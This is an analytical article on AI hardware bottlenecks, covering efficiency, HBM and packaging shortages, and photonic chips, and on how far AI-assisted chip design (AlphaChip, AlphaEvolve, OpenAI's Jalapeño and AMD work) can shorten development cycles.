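The value of such a chip also depends on how fast a developer can add power. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in each of 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a 1.9-fold gain in efficiency adds as much computing capacity as seven months of growth in power. The International Energy Agency expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple over five years. For a developer growing at that pace, the same gain would equal almost three years of growth.

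Jalapeño can't do pre-training, but it can free power for it. If a developer uses half of its gigawatt for serving users and half for training, making the serving half 1.9 times as efficient frees 0.24 gigawatts. Using that power for training raises training capacity by 47%, if the developer can get the extra GPUs.

Jalapeño's advantage almost disappears if packaged chips are scarcer than power. Each chip has only a small lead over a GB200, and filling a gigawatt takes about 800,000 Jalapeños, compared with about 600,000 GB200s. SemiAnalysis also expects most Jalapeños to arrive only in late 2027, when developers could fill the same gigawatt with Rubin GPUs, which are far more efficient than GB200s.

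### Hard-wired chips avoid HBM but use more silicon

Taalas's HC1 is the strongest candidate for avoiding these shortages. The model's weights are built into its circuits, so it doesn't need HBM or the CoWoS packaging used to attach it. The chip is made on TSMC's 6-nanometre process, a variant of its 7-nanometre technology, while the makers of most AI chips compete for 3-nanometre lines. Older lines aren't completely separate, though, because TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production and says it shifts capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes.

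Avoiding HBM by hard-wiring a model takes a large amount of silicon. One copy of DeepSeek R1 would need about 84 chips the size of the HC1, and a standard wafer has room for about 60, so each copy would take up 1.4 wafers. Three B200s could hold the model in 4-bit form, with space left for users' caches, and about 30 B200s fit on a wafer. Hard-wiring would therefore take about 14 times as much wafer area per copy. It could still be worthwhile for a service with enough traffic, because each copy would generate text much faster.

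Cerebras makes a similar trade, using two whole wafers for a 70-gigabyte model that fits on one B200.

Long conversations could make external memory necessary again. Even a whole Cerebras wafer can hold only eight of Llama 3 70B's KV caches for 32,000-token conversations. A hard-wired chip for AI agents would probably have to keep caches in HBM or ordinary DRAM, and both are scarce.

### Photonic chips and older factories

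Optical circuits don't need the smallest features. A silicon waveguide for infrared light is typically about 500 nanometres wide, and light leaks out if it is much narrower. A factory that can't make modern processors can therefore still make good waveguides.

Optical processors made in older factories are especially attractive in China. Since 2022, US export controls have limited Chinese access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and China has not been able to buy the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses for its newest processes. Optical processors could in principle provide computing power without those machines.

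However, the optics are only part of the processor. Lightmatter says its optical processor also contains 50 billion transistors, almost as many as the HC1. The University of Florida's *America's next AI accelerator constraint* describes a hybrid processor that currently uses an optical panel updated only 60 times a second. For a faster version, the researchers want to place layers of optics under electronic logic made below 10 nanometres. They have begun working with a foundry at 7 nanometres, plan to move to 5, and hope to have a prototype as early as 2027. A Chinese laboratory following the same plan would again face the export controls.

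Photonic processors also need precisely aligned optical packaging and lasers, which usually come from other factories because silicon emits light poorly. Most need electronic memory for the weights, and the United States extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. Slower memory might be enough for long prompts, because each read of the weights can serve thousands of tokens, but electronic chips can reduce their need for HBM in the same way.

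Photonic factories are also small. CHIPX, a photonics institute of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, runs a pilot line in Wuxi for lithium niobate, a material used in several recent optical processors. Press reports in 2025 put its capacity at 12,000 six-inch wafers a year, with about 350 chips on each. Those wafers have the same total area as 3,000 of the twelve-inch wafers that TSMC uses, which is less than one day of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2026. If every chip held 256 weights, like the one Ren and colleagues built, a year's output would hold about 1.1 billion weights, too few for one copy of Llama 3 8B. A real system would reload its weights instead of storing them all, but it would still need far more chips than a pilot line can supply.

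Larger manufacturers are expanding photonic production mainly to make links between chips. Wei said in July that TSMC had started production on COUPE, its platform for stacking an electronic chip on a photonic one, and he expects demand from data centres that need more bandwidth with less power. Makers of optical processors could eventually benefit from this capacity, but for now they must compete for lasers and packaging with the companies that make links.

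Conventional electronic chips already give China a larger alternative to optical processors. DIGITIMES expects an advanced process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to account for 14.1% of the world's high-end AI chips in 2027, or about 3.7 million. These chips have serious drawbacks. Tom's Hardware reported in May that only about 20% of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips were usable, and that each is slower than an H100. But they can train and run language models, which no optical processor has done at a comparable scale.

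## Can AI-designed chips shorten the cycle?

Factories and memory plants take years to expand, but companies can change a chip's design much sooner, and language models now do part of the design work. If the models do it well enough, better models could lead to better chips, which would help train better models.

### From architecture to data centre

Engineers start with the architecture, which sets how many multipliers and how much memory a chip has, and how its parts exchange data. They then write a register-transfer level (RTL) description in a hardware language such as Verilog, specifying what each part of the circuit stores and calculates in every clock cycle. Synthesis software turns this description into logic gates, and other tools place the gates and route the wires between them. Before sending the design to the factory, a step called tape-out, designers check that signals arrive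 on time, that the chip works as specified and that the factory can make it.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* explains that each stage takes several rounds, because designers have to balance power, performance and area (PPA). Companies rarely publish the time each stage takes, so these are only rough figures for a large chip:

| Stage | Usual time | Can software shorten it? |
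|---|---|---|
| Architecture | a few months | partly |
| Circuit description and verification | about a year | yes |
| Layout | six months to a year, overlapping with verification | yes |
| Manufacture and packaging of the first chips | four to six months | hardly |
| Tests of the first chips, and software for them | several months | partly |
| Volume production and installation | six months to a year or more | hardly |

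Manufacturing is slow because a factory builds a chip layer by layer. A common rule of thumb is a little over a day per layer, so a chip with 80 layers takes about three months, plus time for packaging. Even Taalas, which changes only two layers of an otherwise finished design, allows two months.

### Nine months or sixteen?

OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance ASIC. Shan and colleagues give about 16 months because they count from the first hiring in mid-2024. That puts tape-out around autumn 2025, so OpenAI's nine months must have started in early 2025. Shan and colleagues say design work had already begun in 2024, so the nine months probably leave out some early planning.

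Tape-out came less than halfway to deployment. Engineering samples were running in the laboratory by June 2026, and OpenAI planned the first deployment for the end of the year, about 14 months after tape-out and 23 months in all by OpenAI's count. If the design had taken 18 months instead of nine, the total would have been 32 months, so halving the design time made the whole process 1.4 times as fast, and even instant design would have left the 14 months after tape-out.

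A fast schedule also doesn't prove that AI shortened it. Google designed, verified, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), long before language models could help. That chip was much simpler than Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues think AI sped up Jalapeño's design, but they also credit OpenAI's spending, pragmatic choices and strong team.

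### AlphaChip and the dispute over its layouts

Google's AlphaChip, first described in 2020, uses reinforcement learning for one step of chip layout. An agent places large blocks, such as memories, one at a time on a grid. Another program arranges the small logic cells around them, and the agent receives a score based on wire length, density and congestion. These measures are quick to calculate and stand in for the power, speed and area of the finished layout. In *Nature* in 2021, Google's researchers claimed that the method produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts in less than six hours.

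Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) disagree in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. In their tests, human experts and simulated annealing both did better than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing is a much older method that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less and less often.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the critics' original study had not run the method properly. They said it skipped pre-training on other layouts, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training too early and tested designs for older manufacturing technology. Pre-training makes the method much faster. On one open processor design, an agent without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained agent reached in six.

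Cheng and colleagues repeated the tests with Google's pre-trained model, 7-nanometre designs, almost ten times as many data-collecting processes and twice the suggested number of training rounds. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better, with far less computing. The critics also point out that Google had not released all of its data and code by November 2025. Both sides have a stake in the result, since Goldie and colleagues developed AlphaChip and Kahng helped develop a rival placement method.

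Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in its TPUs. Goldie and colleagues count 10 in the v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. They also report a blind internal comparison in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, not counting ties, though licence terms prevent them from publishing the details. Google probably wouldn't put poor layouts in chips it depends on, but its use of AlphaChip doesn't show whether the tool beats the best alternatives. Neither side measured whether AlphaChip made a TPU available sooner. Google announced Trillium in May 2024, 19 months after its tape-out in October 2022, so saving even several weeks on layout would have shortened the chip's development only slightly.

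### AlphaEvolve's circuit

AlphaEvolve changes the circuits themselves. Gemini models propose pieces of code, automatic tests score them, and the system bases further proposals on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found unnecessary bits in a matrix-multiplication circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. Google added the change to an upcoming TPU after checking that the circuit still worked correctly.

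This kind of task suits AI well because software can check the answer. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs, so a computer could test them all. For larger circuits, verification tools can often prove that the old and new versions are equivalent. It is much harder to check whether a new architecture will suit the models in use two years later.

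Google DeepMind gave no figure for the area or power saved. A year later, its *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in TPU design and reported that in two days it had found better rules for managing a cache, work that had previously taken people months.

### OpenAI's results on Jalapeño and AMD's chips

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published the most detailed figures so far. Its engineers had started using o3-mini, an early reasoning model, on Jalapeño in early 2025. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models reduced the area of the logic cells by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier took up 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The manufactured chip contains these changes, and OpenAI says they work.

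With 10% less area per matrix unit, a designer could fit 11% more units into the same space. The saving for the whole chip is smaller, because memory and connections also take up room. If the two units' logic made up half of the chip, the reductions would save 5 to 6.5% of its total area. The reductions also do little to speed up decode when memory bandwidth limits it.

OpenAI reports an improvement of up to 14% in PPA, a combined measure of power, performance and area, on parts of AMD's flagship GPU design, compared with an already heavily optimised version. It calls this "roughly a year of progress" in less than five months. A model rewrote the RTL and used Synopsys tools to check that each block still behaved the same way. The 14% is the best result, and PPA doesn't measure speed alone, so AMD's next GPU won't necessarily be 14% faster.

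OpenAI says AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and has verified single-digit gains on key blocks of its next flagship CPU. These claims rest on OpenAI's word. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* also attributes the chip-design results to OpenAI and quotes nobody from AMD. AMD confirmed the wider partnership in July, describing joint work on its Helios systems and GPU software.

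#### Tests on two open processors

OpenAI also tested five of its models on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processor cores of the kind found in microcontrollers. The first task was to increase the number of instructions per second:

throughput = instructions per clock cycle × clock frequency

A core that completes 0.5 instructions per cycle at 200 megahertz executes 100 million instructions per second. A redesign that completes 0.8 per cycle at 150 megahertz executes 120 million, so it is better despite the slower clock. A design scored zero if it failed a correctness check or used more than 16 times the original area.

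With about 112,000 tokens per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both cores. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, according to ITHome. OpenAI gave the best design it found for each core a score of 1, so the scores compare models and don't show how much faster the cores became.

All five models did better in a second task, designing a core from written requirements. OpenAI warns that this may be partly because the models could leave out features that mattered little in the test, such as performance counters and some instructions. The area limit was also very generous, and the clock speeds were estimated before physical layout. A commercial designer could rarely accept a core 16 times larger in return for more speed.

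OpenAI is working with Synopsys on GPT-Synopsys, a model that will operate professional design tools. Synopsys launched a reinforcement-learning tool for optimising chips' power, performance and area in 2020, so the new model has to improve on a process that is already partly automated.

Language models can also help after tape-out. A new chip needs kernels, the short programs that carry out operations such as attention. OpenAI says Codex, its coding agent, helped the team get three open models running fast on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts.

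### Three feedback loops

Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes three ways in which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and code. In the chip-technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, AI and robots help make more of them. The delays differ greatly:

| Loop | Main delay | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Software | testing and deploying new code | days to months |
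| Chip technology | design, manufacture and installation | one to three years |
| Chip production | building factories and equipment | several years |

AlphaEvolve has also sped up the software used to train Gemini. It made one kernel 23% faster, which cut the model's training time by 1%. Amdahl's law implies that the kernel had taken about 5% of the original training time. The gain is small, but Google could use it on TPUs it already had.

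In its June announcement of Jalapeño, OpenAI argues that better infrastructure makes training and serving more efficient, which leads to more capable models, more revenue and further improvements in infrastructure. Jalapeño is a weak example of this loop because OpenAI did not design it for training (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). Improvements to AMD's GPUs, which can train models, would contribute more directly to this loop.

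#### What 14% is worth

Suppose, generously, that the whole 14% became extra training speed at no extra cost. With training compute growing about fivefold a year, a one-time gain of 14% is worth

log 1.14 / log 5 ≈ 0.08 years

or about 30 days of growth. Compared only with the improvement in chips' performance per dollar, which has been about 49% a year, it is worth four months. The gain also has to wait for manufacture. Over the 23 months from Jalapeño's initial design to its planned deployment, training compute would grow 22-fold at the same fivefold rate.

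The gain would matter much more if designers could repeat it. An improvement of 14% every five months comes to 37% a year. Combined with the existing 49%, that would double performance per dollar every year. But OpenAI has shown only one such improvement, and a circuit has a limited number of unnecessary gates to remove. Customers would also receive several rounds of improvements at once, because a chip's design can't change after tape-out.

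Shorter design times could be worth more than smaller circuits. At the recent rate of improvement, if every new chip arrived nine months earlier, buyers on any given date would get about 1.35 times the performance per dollar. This gain would happen once, and progress would then continue at the old rate. A chip that needs HBM4 or TSMC's next process also can't go into production before they do, even if its design is finished early.

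Companies can also release chips more often by having several teams work in parallel, without designing each chip faster. Peddie reports in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* that Google has gone from releasing a new TPU every two years to releasing two in one year. That change alone doesn't show how much AI has shortened the design work.

#### When a loop speeds up

Feedback accelerates progress only if each improvement makes the next one at least as large or brings it sooner. Suppose a 14% gain in chips led to a model that found another 7%, and the next model found 3.5%. If the gains kept halving, they would level off at a total of about 28%, and at 23 months per round the first three would take almost six years. If each round instead produced a larger gain than the last, progress would speed up, but only as fast as factories could deliver the new chips.

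OpenAI's tests on the small processors don't show which case is more realistic. Its newer models design circuits better, but they also had better training methods and probably far more than 14% extra compute. To measure the hardware loop, researchers would need to know how much the new chips alone improved the models' design work.

AI has barely begun to speed up production of the chips it runs on. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times faster. That may help engineers develop a manufacturing process sooner, but TSMC estimates that a new generation of manufacturing still takes five to seven years to reach high volume.
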